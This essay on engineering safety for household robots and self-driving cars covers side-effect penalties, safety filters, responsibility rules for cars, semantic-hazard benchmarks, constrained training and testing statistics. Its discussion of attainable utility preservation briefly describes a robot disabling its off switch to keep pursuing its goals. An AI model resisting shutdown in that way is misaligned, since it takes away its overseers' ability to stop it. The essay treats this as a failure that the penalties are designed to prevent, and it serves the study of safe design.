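R is the reachability of state x. It is 1 if the world is already in x, lower if reaching x takes many steps, and 0 if x cannot be reached. Breaking a vase sets R to 0 for every state in which that vase is whole. Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Write Qᵢ(a) for how well the robot could still achieve goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) for the same after doing nothing. The robot's score for an action is then

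score(a) = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

Damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so a robot that keeps its options open for other goals will probably also avoid damage its designers forgot to mention. These other goals can even be random. In a test where the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out, five random goals were enough to prevent this.

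Turner and colleagues' formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every difference can also discourage improvements that people want.

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best, averaged over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in the sushi, vase and box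 worlds. Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including the off switch. Their full method passed all five, an earlier form of relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary learner passed two.

These results show that the penalties can work when a computer has a perfect model of a tiny world, but they provide little evidence about whether the penalties would work in a kitchen. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Attainable utility needs less computation, but the robot still has to predict how each action affects its other goals, and the penalty can't account for a vase that the robot's model omits.

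### Who has reason to choose λ well

Turner and colleagues suggest setting λ cautiously, by starting at a high value, where the robot does nothing, and lowering it until the robot becomes useful. In the cup example, a designer who started at 20 would see the robot begin to take the long route just below 15, and could stop there before it had broken a vase. The right value also depends on how the designer scales the change. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, which removed every other option. This made the fraction in their formula 1, so with a task reward of 1, no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

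*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ automatically during operation. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that tune a threshold to control how often errors happen. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable, and a limit on the average rate does not rule out harm in any particular case.

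Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to make that decision well. If each point is worth €1 to the household, the vase costs €10, and the carpet costs €2 to clean, then the short route has a real value of 6 − 10 = −€4 and the long route 3 − 2 = €1. Suppose also that the manufacturer can charge customers what an errand is worth to them.

A manufacturer that pays for all the damage gains most from the long route, so it wants λ between 3.75 and 15. Setting λ at 10, the real cost of a unit of change, would also select the right plan on other errands, because each plan's score would equal its real value. A manufacturer that pays only a third of the damage, the share the jury assigned to Tesla, gains €2.67 from the short route and €2.33 from the long one, so it would do better to let the vase break. If it expected to pay twice the damage, it would lose €1 even on the long route and would rather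 sell a robot that stayed still.

The manufacturer's task is harder than the example suggests, because relative reachability treats a jam jar and an heirloom alike. Breaking either makes some states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The owner knows which vase came from her grandmother, so the manufacturer needs to give her a way to tell the robot. If she has a way to do so and doesn't use it, she has a weaker claim to compensation when the robot breaks the heirloom.

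### Checking each movement

A robot penalized for causing harm may still plan to cause it if the reward is big enough. To protect a child in the hall, most people would want a limit that applies however big the reward is. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break such a limit. The planner or learned policy can be as complicated as its makers like, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

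One type of limit, called a shield, works with a list of possible situations and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A shield in front of the policy removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, while a shield behind the policy lets it choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

Before the robot acts, the shield's software treats safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the robot has a strategy for never entering a forbidden state, whatever its surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot in safe states. Near a closed door, for example, it would forbid any speed too fast for the robot to stop in time if a child came out.

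This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the model of the world that the designers gave the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that builds the model automatically for simulated grids and computes the shield once, before training. In one grid the agent may slip into lava, and in another an adversary chases it. Users can set different thresholds for the shield, which matters when the floor is slippery and every action carries some risk. Nobody has a model of a family's living room that is as complete as the models of these grids.

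Robots also move continuously, not from square to square. For continuous movement, engineers use control barrier functions, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only commands u for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

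The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. So h may fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and it must not fall on the boundary itself. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore never leaves it. If the policy's command k breaks the condition, the filter picks the permitted command u closest to k by minimising ½‖u − k‖².

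Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a child who is standing still. Let D be the distance between them, so that h = D − 0.5, and let α(h) equal h. The robot may then approach at no more than D − 0.5 metres per second. If weeks of praise have taught it to travel at 1.2 metres per second, the filter does not slow it until it is 1.7 metres from the child. At 1 metre, it may approach at only 0.5 metres per second. The filter keeps the robot from coming within 0.5 metres of the child without changing the learned habit.

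This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.72 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.22 metres away. Ames and colleagues deal with weak brakes by choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and counting a state as safe only if that manoeuvre would keep the robot within its limits. This shrinks the safe set, so a heavy robot with weak brakes has to slow down much earlier.

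A moving child is harder to protect. If she is 1 metre away and walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the formula requires the robot to back away at 0.5 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, the robot has no permitted command. A filter that ruled out every such situation in advance would have to keep the robot out of any room a child might enter.

### When perception fails

The filter relies on the distance to the child that the robot's sensors and software report, which may be wrong. If they report 2 metres when she is 1 metre away, the filter allows the robot to approach at 1.5 metres per second, three times the correct limit. If the software does not detect her, the filter has no distance to check.

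Control barrier functions tolerate some errors. Ames and colleagues show that the condition that keeps the robot in the safe set also drives it back towards safety if noise or a slightly wrong model pushes it out. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse what happens when the equations for the robot's motion are somewhat wrong. A designer can also add a margin, for example by subtracting 0.3 metres from every distance reading if the sensor may be wrong by that much. None of this helps when the robot fails to detect a person, because that error has no useful bound.

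The driverless car accidents described earlier involved errors of this kind. Uber's software kept losing its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement, and Cruise's lost track of the woman its taxi dragged. A filter that relied on the same software for information would have repeated both mistakes. A filter is most useful when it has its own sensors and software. Volvo's emergency braking could have been such a check in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off.

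### Limits on place, speed and force

Simpler limits need less information. An owner can bar a robot from the stairs, and the manufacturer can cap its speed and the force of its arms. A cap built into the motors still works when the cameras fail to detect a child.

The energy of a moving robot rises with the square of its speed. A 60-kilogram humanoid carries 30 joules at 1 metre per second. At half that speed it carries 7.5 joules and needs only a quarter of the distance to stop at the same braking rate, but a 10-metre trip to the kitchen takes 20 seconds instead of 10. A force cap has a similar drawback, since an arm too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to lift a full pan.

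Different parties are suited to setting different limits. Owners know which rooms are dangerous, but they can't test how hard an arm hits. Figure's former safety chief claimed that its robots could fracture a skull. If that is true, only the manufacturer could have safely discovered the problem and fixed it. Unlike a force cap, a map of forbidden rooms also works only if the robot locates itself correctly.

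Speed and force caps are of little use on a motorway, because caps low enough to make a car harmless would make it too slow to drive there. Cars need limits that depend on what other drivers may do.

### A formal rule of blame for cars

The car-technology company Mobileye proposed such limits in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the observation that no driver can be absolutely safe. A car in the middle lane with others on every side can't stop them all from hitting it, and it can avoid that position only by staying parked.

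Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that testing alone can show a car is safe, and would rather prove that its planner obeys a rule. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

The rule comes from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. RSS turns it into five instructions:

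1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move in front of them.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care wherever your view is limited.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

For the first instruction, a car must keep a gap long enough for a bad but reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes less hard. The minimum gap is

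d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

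Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the gap to 22.0 metres.

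This works because two cars can't collide without first coming closer than the minimum gap. When that happens, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula allows for the distance the rear car travels while doing so, so it never reaches the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to confirm that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. It also turned the model into code so that researchers could look for mismatches in simulation.

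The guarantee depends on the values assumed in the formula. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the required gap grows to 65.4 metres, as if every car ahead were stationary. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the 40.4-metre gap and 2,670 at the 22.0-metre gap.

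A manufacturer that wants its cars to drive briskly therefore has a reason to claim that their brakes are strong. If it claims a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared and a car manages only 4 on a wet road, that car will be 18.4 metres too close to the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for ice, snow and rain. That would stop companies from competing by letting their cars follow more closely, though the regulator would still need to know how well each car brakes.

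### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS is meant to ensure that a car will not cause an accident, but people could still get hurt in accidents that others cause. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, notes that the rules would bring accidents to zero if all cars followed them. However, there will be human drivers on the road who don't follow them.

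Suppose the front driver sees a child and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, above the assumed maximum of 8. The car behind kept exactly 40.4 metres away but needed 45.4, so it may hit the front car. Under RSS, the rear car did nothing wrong and the front driver broke the rules by braking too hard, though few people would blame her for that.

The fifth instruction requires an RSS car to brake or steer away from a crash, even one that another driver would be to blame for, if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. Under this rule, the car in Tempe would have had to brake for Herzberg even if she was wrong to cross there, provided that its software had tracked her. But none of the five instructions covers what Cruise's taxi did after its collision. Even if the taxi had satisfied a rule about causing collisions, Cruise would have needed another rule about people trapped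 under the car.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) treat harm separately from blame. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default. They imagine an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its passenger, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less severely than the collision would have. The car harmed Bob if the default is the safe journey he expected, but not if it is the collision. Beckers and colleagues accept that people may disagree about the default, much as designers disagree about the baseline for a side-effect penalty.

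RSS also makes the story look less like a dilemma, and a rule that keeps a car out of dilemmas is often more useful than a theory of how to resolve them. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 240 metres in 8 seconds. Even with the weaker brakes in the example above, it needs only 135 metres to react and stop behind a stationary car. Unless its brakes had failed, the car in the story should have stopped in its lane.

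The difference between avoiding blame and avoiding harm matters most if a legislature makes RSS the legal standard of care. A manufacturer whose cars followed the formula would then not be negligent, and victims of the remaining accidents would bear their own losses. The company would gain nothing by having its cars keep a distance of 46 metres on a quiet road, even though the extra distance would have almost no drawback. Under manufacturer residual liability, the company would pay for the remaining accidents, so it would have a reason to make its cars safer than the formula requires.

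A rule based on blame also works poorly in a home. Drivers can fairly expect other drivers to keep to their lanes and brake reasonably. A toddler has no duty of care, so a robot's plans can't depend on her acting carefully. The fourth instruction, about limited visibility, is the one worth using in a home, because a robot can slow down at every doorway regardless of who might be behind it.

### Dangers that distance does not measure

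A robot can keep its distance, move slowly and use little force, and still put a soft toy on a hot stove. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call avoiding such mistakes semantic safety, because it depends on what objects and situations mean. Their other examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and pointing a knife at a person. Nobody can write a barrier function for each of these mistakes, so developers rely on vision-language models, AI systems that interpret images and text together.

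Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a test called ASIMOV of how well such models recognise danger. They took ordinary images from robots and people doing chores, and asked one model to suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot. A second model edited the image, and the first then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences. Other questions came from hospital reports of real injuries. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and must decide whether to leave without putting up warning signs.

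The full collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training. The test portion has 310 situations and 2,273 instructions, and people had judged 1,140 of those instructions. A model passes a question if its answer matches people's judgment of whether an instruction is undesirable. The right answer can depend on context, since grabbing a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler.

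The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that the model reads before it judges an instruction. Rules generated from the dangerous situations gave the best result, 84.3% agreement with human judgements, which was better than with human-written rules or none. Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

A model that disagrees with people on about one instruction in six should not be the only protection in a kitchen. But the score is not an accident rate, because the questions are deliberately difficult, some disagreements are more about preferences than injuries, and answering a question about a picture differs from controlling a robot arm. The models were also early. Sermanet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate the questions, and Google has since released several newer generations.

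A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers situations closer to those real robots face. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested the main models of September 2025 on written injury scenarios, videos of developing danger, and a particular robot's physical limits. In one task, the model has to point to the objects that a robot's safety instructions allow it to handle. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers to one example of this task.

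*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, summarises three weaknesses found by that test. Models were better at interpreting danger in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot's body, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The third weakness is a problem for manufacturers because a small model may miss a danger that a large remote model would recognise, but the remote model may respond too late.

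In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in simulated and real-time monitoring of household robots. They test whether vision-language models detect unsafe actions as they happen, and propose a two-level monitor to balance speed against accuracy. They report that it balances the two better than the alternatives, but they also find that current models are seriously limited in their ability to detect danger.

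A model that can recognise danger may not be the one that controls the robot's movements. *HazardArena* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which do control movement, on pairs of tasks, one safe and one hazardous, and records whether each model attempts, commits to and completes the task. On several tasks, the models committed to the hazardous version at least as often as to the safe one. The commitment rate was 0.80 for the hazardous version and 0.78 for the safe version of a task involving an electrical outlet, and 0.72 and 0.65 respectively for one involving contamination of a dog's bowl.

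The separate stages matter because a clumsy robot can look safe. If it tries to push an object into a live socket but drops it first, a test that counts only completed tasks records no hazard. *HazardArena* counts a failure as a refusal only if the robot also shows little sign of starting the dangerous action. Its physical trials used unpowered fixtures and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. They were a small check on the simulation and did not measure how often home robots would take such actions.

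### Several imperfect layers

Google combines several checks because no single one is reliable enough. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about the meaning of an action before moving and can also trigger low-level systems such as collision avoidance. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 with ASIMOV-Agentic, a new test of how a model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims that the accompanying reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear.

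Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison works only if the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss one danger in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about one in a thousand. But if all three depend on a camera that fails to show a child one time in fifty, the system will miss the child at least that often. A fourth check that uses the same camera would not help, but a force cap or a separate distance sensor might.

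Written rules have the advantage that people other than engineers can read and change them. Sermanet and colleagues reject a universal constitution because laws, cultures and workplaces differ, and *ARC* notes that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A manufacturer can write a general rule about allergies, but it can't know that a particular child is allergic to peanuts, so it should let her parents add a rule about peanuts and test that the robot follows it.

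## Limiting what a robot may learn and when

A parent who tests the rule about peanuts finds out how the robot behaves that day, but if the robot keeps learning, it may behave differently a month later. The manufacturer therefore also has to decide what training may change and when the robot may start using a changed policy.

### Where learning errors enter

Many household robots start by imitating people. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that a robot trained only by imitation can perform no better than its demonstrations. If the people who recorded them turned corners too tightly in an empty hall, the robot will too.

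Rewards have a similar weakness, because they often score only whether the robot finished the task. *SafeStage* (2026) calls a run an "unsafe success" if it completes the instruction but is physically unsafe, sometimes because it leaves a hazard behind. For example, a robot might deliver hot tea as instructed but leave it at the edge of a low table. If its maker uses every successful run as a training example, other robots will learn to do the same.

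Trial and error, or reinforcement learning, can help a robot outperform the people who demonstrate tasks to it, but only if it tries actions whose results nobody knows yet. The review mentions QT-Opt, an early project in which robots learned to grasp from more than 580,000 real attempts. A failed grasp over a laboratory bin does little harm, but the same failure with a kettle of hot water in a family kitchen could scald someone. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) makes the general point that unsafe exploration has physical consequences for robots, unlike for language models.

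Robots also make errors in conditions unlike those they trained in, and their own movements often lead them there. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how small movement errors add up until the robot's cameras show scenes unlike any it learned from. A robot that turns slightly late in the hall may end up near the wall at an angle that no demonstrator recorded, and its next movement is then little better than a guess.

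A robot's sound policy can change after sale through the user's praise or the company's updates. The manufacturer controls the demonstrations, reward and practice used to train the robot. Owners have some influence over which unfamiliar conditions it meets because they choose the rooms where it is used. But if the robot keeps learning during use, anyone who talks to it may be training it.

### A budget for harm

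Engineers can limit harm within the training itself by giving the robot a cost as well as a reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier work on this problem. Training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, and E means the average over many runs. The factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later steps less weight. The limit d is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

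In the 2017 method, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) explains, each update to the policy also has to respect the limit. Recent robot research more often uses a multiplier, λ, which puts a price on violations. Training then maximises reward − λ × cost, and after each batch of runs the software changes the price:

new λ = λ + α × (average cost − d), or zero if that is negative.

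α sets how fast λ changes. In the side-effect penalty described earlier, the designer had to choose λ. Here the designer chooses d, and training searches for the corresponding λ.

Suppose a robot is learning to carry cups through a hall. A scraped wall counts as 1 point of harm and a broken wrist as 1,000. A fast habit earns 10 points of reward per errand and causes 0.05 points of harm on average, while a careful habit earns 8 and causes 0.005. The designer sets the harm limit, d, at 0.01. The weight on harm, λ, starts at zero, so the fast habit scores higher. Its harm is over the limit, so λ rises. At 44.4 the two habits score the same. Above that, the careful habit scores higher, harm drops below the limit, and λ starts to fall again.

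The best policy under this limit is a mixture in which the robot uses the fast habit on one errand in nine. The average cost is then exactly 0.01 and the average reward is 8.2, slightly more than with careful driving alone. A robot that maximises reward will incur as much cost as the limit allows.

### Why a limit on the average permits disasters

A robot that scrapes a wall once in 100 errands and never hurts anyone meets the limit of 0.01. A robot that never touches a wall but breaks someone's wrist once in 100,000 errands also meets it. If 10,000 households each send a robot of the second kind on 20 errands a day, the robots will together break about two wrists a day without exceeding the limit.

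The designer could give a broken wrist a higher harm score, but the score affects training only if a broken wrist occurs during training. A practice run of 10,000 errands has about a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the software would estimate the average harm score as zero and lower λ.

The standard formulation has this weakness, since it limits only the expected cost, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually leaves safety a "soft objective", and it adds a safety filter.

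Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, change what training measures. They define a safety margin ℓ for each moment, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Leaving out a discount for later moments, the value of a situation is

V = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest ℓ the robot will reach from there.

If V is zero or more, the robot can still stay safe indefinitely. Suppose the safety margin ℓ is the distance to a child minus 0.5 metres. A run in which the robot passes her at distances of 2, 1.5, 0.3 and 2 metres is unsafe because its smallest margin is −0.2 metres, even though its average distance is 1.45 metres.

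During training, a separate network estimates this value. The policy learns only from the task reward when the network estimates that the robot can stay safe, and otherwise learns only to get back to safety. The method therefore doesn't allow the robot a set amount of safety violations in exchange for speed. Because the network learns its estimates from limited data, Tayal and Nambi report measured results and don't claim to guarantee safety.

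### What safe training has achieved

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the multiplier method to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object by searching several rooms, pick one up from a surface, or do both. The homes included narrow corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, collections of fragile objects, objects about to fall, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Most violations counted as 1 point for each unsafe step.

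They compared the result with a policy trained from the same starting point but only for success, and with another whose reward included a penalty for violations.

| Task | Success only: success, cost | Penalty in the reward: success, cost | Multiplier: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
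| Find and fetch | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with training for success alone, constrained training cut the total cost by 84%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. In tasks that the researchers had made practically impossible, the success-only policy incurred an average cost of 71.7 by repeatedly hitting things, compared with 2.2 for the constrained policy. This matters in a home, where a robot will often face chores it cannot finish.

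However, the limit was generous. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the success-only policy's cost, or about 2.3 unsafe steps per run for finding an object. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but no parent would base a limit on how often a robot trained only for success hits things. The researchers also report that runs with a cost above 10 disappeared. This can hardly be true of fetching, where the average cost was already about 8.

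Tayal and Nambi retested the same method in 2026 and counted a run as successful only if it contained no violation. By this standard, the method succeeded 59% of the time at finding an object and 34% at fetching one. The two papers report similar average costs, which suggests that their tests are comparable. If so, nearly half of the fetches and about a third of the searches that Zhang and colleagues counted as successes contained a violation.

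Tayal and Nambi's own method did better in all five of their simulated tests, with 200 runs in each:

| Test | Multiplier: clean success, cost | *ShieldVLA*: clean success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car past obstacles | 22%, 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Driving a small robot through a cluttered room | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Finding an object in a home | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Finding and fetching | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
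| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

Their headline figure is a 57% reduction in cost, though the five reductions in their results average 47%. When they kept the same safety network but used it to set a penalty, as a multiplier would, clean success in the cluttered room fell from 54% to 33%. Separating the two kinds of learning therefore seems to explain much of the gain. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

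Two other systems from 2026 have been tested in small physical trials. In a simulated test with obstacles, *SafeDojo* (2026) achieved 53% clean success, compared with 45% for the older multiplier method. When the obstacles were in places that training had not covered, the two methods tied at just under 50%. On a real robot arm, *SafeDojo* completed 70% of its runs cleanly across five tasks, but its developers warn that there were few trials. Its results also depended on the starting value of the multiplier, so engineers still have to tune the method. On one simulated task, clean success was 58% with a starting value of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

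*VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a small safety policy, trained only in simulation, to an existing model. On a real arm that stowed and stacked objects among obstacles, it cut the collision rate from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised the success rate from 0–20% to 47–60%. Each figure comes from 15 trials. An extra camera located the obstacles by printed markers, so the tests don't show whether the arm would avoid an unmarked obstacle, such as a toddler.

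Training can remove many violations without making the robot worse at its job. But in the best of these results, about a third of the runs still failed or included a violation. Those rates do not predict accidents at home, because the tests are harder than most chores. Even so, a manufacturer could not rely on this kind of training without a separate limit, such as a speed cap.

### Practising where nobody gets hurt

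A robot cannot learn to avoid collisions from data that contain none. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model in simple one-room scenes without special hazards, its safety cost when finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Tayal and Nambi's method likewise needs enough experience near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is hard to get when accidents are rare.

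The manufacturer should therefore let the robot learn from dangerous situations where its mistakes do no harm. *SafeDojo* uses a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each movement, and the policy practises inside those predictions. For each group of tasks, the developers trained the model on 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. The real arm needed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. However, prediction errors accumulate over a long task. The training data also record whether a collision happened but not how hard it was, so this training doesn't teach a robot to prefer brushing a sleeve to striking a face.

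Companies can also train robots on recorded data without any new practice, which the review of vision-language-action models describes as a lower-risk alternative. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) pairs each failure from a real robot with a human operator's correction, then trains the policy away from the failed movement and towards the corrected one. This makes good use of accidents and near misses if the operator notices them. An operator who steps in only when the robot drops something will not correct it for passing too close to a child.

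If a robot hurts someone in a way that its maker could easily have simulated, the maker should not be able to use missing data as an excuse. Owners and users cannot supply that data, and they should not have to stage near misses with their own children so that the robot can learn to avoid them.

### What a clean test record proves

A manufacturer can freeze a robot's policy at sale or let each robot keep learning. Frozen robots follow the same rules in every home until the next update. A frozen robot won't pick up a dangerous habit from praise, but it also won't learn that a family's dog sleeps behind the kitchen door, and it will repeat a mistake until the manufacturer corrects it. Freezing prevents only some learning errors, because the robot will still meet unfamiliar conditions.

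Its greatest advantage is that test results stay relevant. Let f be the true rate of serious failures per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−fn). A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−fn) to 0.05 gives fn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about

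f = 3/n.

To show that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a company needs 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. A thousand robots working 10 hours a day would need 30 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 47 days for the same robots. A start-up with 20 robots would need more than four years even if none of them failed.

Even at one serious failure per 100,000 hours of work, a fleet of 100,000 robots each working 10 hours a day would cause an average of 10 such failures a day.

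The calculation assumes that testing resembles use and that somebody notices every failure. If a toddler was near the robot for only 1% of the test, 300,000 hours without a failure include just 3,000 with a toddler nearby. The bound for a robot near a toddler is then one failure in 1,000 hours, which is far too weak for a family with small children. The company would do better to test dangerous situations deliberately than to add hours in empty flats.

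Each substantive update weakens the evidence, because the robots ran their failure-free hours under the old policy. A company that updates 1,000 robots every week collects 70,000 hours on each version. If there are no failures, that is enough to show a rate of less than one in about 23,000 hours. The company doesn't always have to start from zero after an update. A change to the robot's voice has little to do with how it moves, and engineers can replay old test situations to check that nothing else changed. But when the company retrains the network that controls the arms, it can't assume that any movement has stayed exactly the same.

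Continued learning is much harder to test. Once 1,000 robots have learned from 1,000 families, they run 1,000 different policies, and one robot's record is weaker evidence about the others. After 30 days, each robot's record covers 300 hours, which rules out only failure rates above one in 100 hours. A single robot would need 82 years to show that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, and it couldn't learn during that time.

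### Between frozen and free

A manufacturer can let the robot learn what people prefer without letting it change how it avoids harm. The robot might learn which mug the father uses, where to put it and how fast to walk, up to a maximum speed. Praise would not change how far it stays from people. If users can teach it five speeds and four heights for handing over a cup, the manufacturer can test all 20 combinations before sale. The separation is never perfect, since someone could teach the robot to put hot drinks where a child can reach them, but it leaves the manufacturer with a short list of risks to consider.

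For larger changes, robots can send recordings to the manufacturer, which trains a new policy on its own computers. Engineers test the new policy before any robot in a home uses it. Families may reasonably object to sending a company video of their hall, so the manufacturer should need the owner's consent, and the robot should still work safely if she refuses.

The company can then release the new policy in stages. Suppose an update has a hidden fault that causes an average of one accident every 10,000 hours. If 100 robots use it for 10 hours a day over 30 days, they will have three accidents on average, and a 95% chance of at least one. If the company sends the same update to 100,000 robots at once, it can expect 100 accidents on the first day. Staging still puts the first households in danger, so they should be volunteers who know the risk, and preferably have no children living in the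 home.

A staged release is of little use unless the company can undo it. The company should keep the previous policy and store separately what each household has taught its robot. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a rise in emergency stops, because managers who want the new features will otherwise be tempted to wait for more evidence before rolling back. Owners should have a button that erases what the robot has learned at home and restores the tested version.

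Regulators can approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices whose software uses machine learning, through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. A plan for a home robot might allow retraining to recognise new objects but require a fresh review before anyone changes the minimum distance the robot keeps from people. This would suit companies that improve their robots often, although a plan with vague limits would in effect permit any change.

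### Writing down what the robot learns to do

All these controls require the company to know what its robot is learning to maximise and how that has changed. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document for this purpose. Existing "model cards" describe what a finished model is for and how well it performs. A Reward Report also covers the choices behind the training, starts before the system goes into use, and changes along with it. For the robot in the hall, it might include the following entries:

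- **Intent:** deliver objects quickly, without contact with people or fragile things.
- **Reward:** time to delivery, plus praise from users.
- **Alternatives rejected:** ignoring praise altogether, because early users wanted the robot to adapt.
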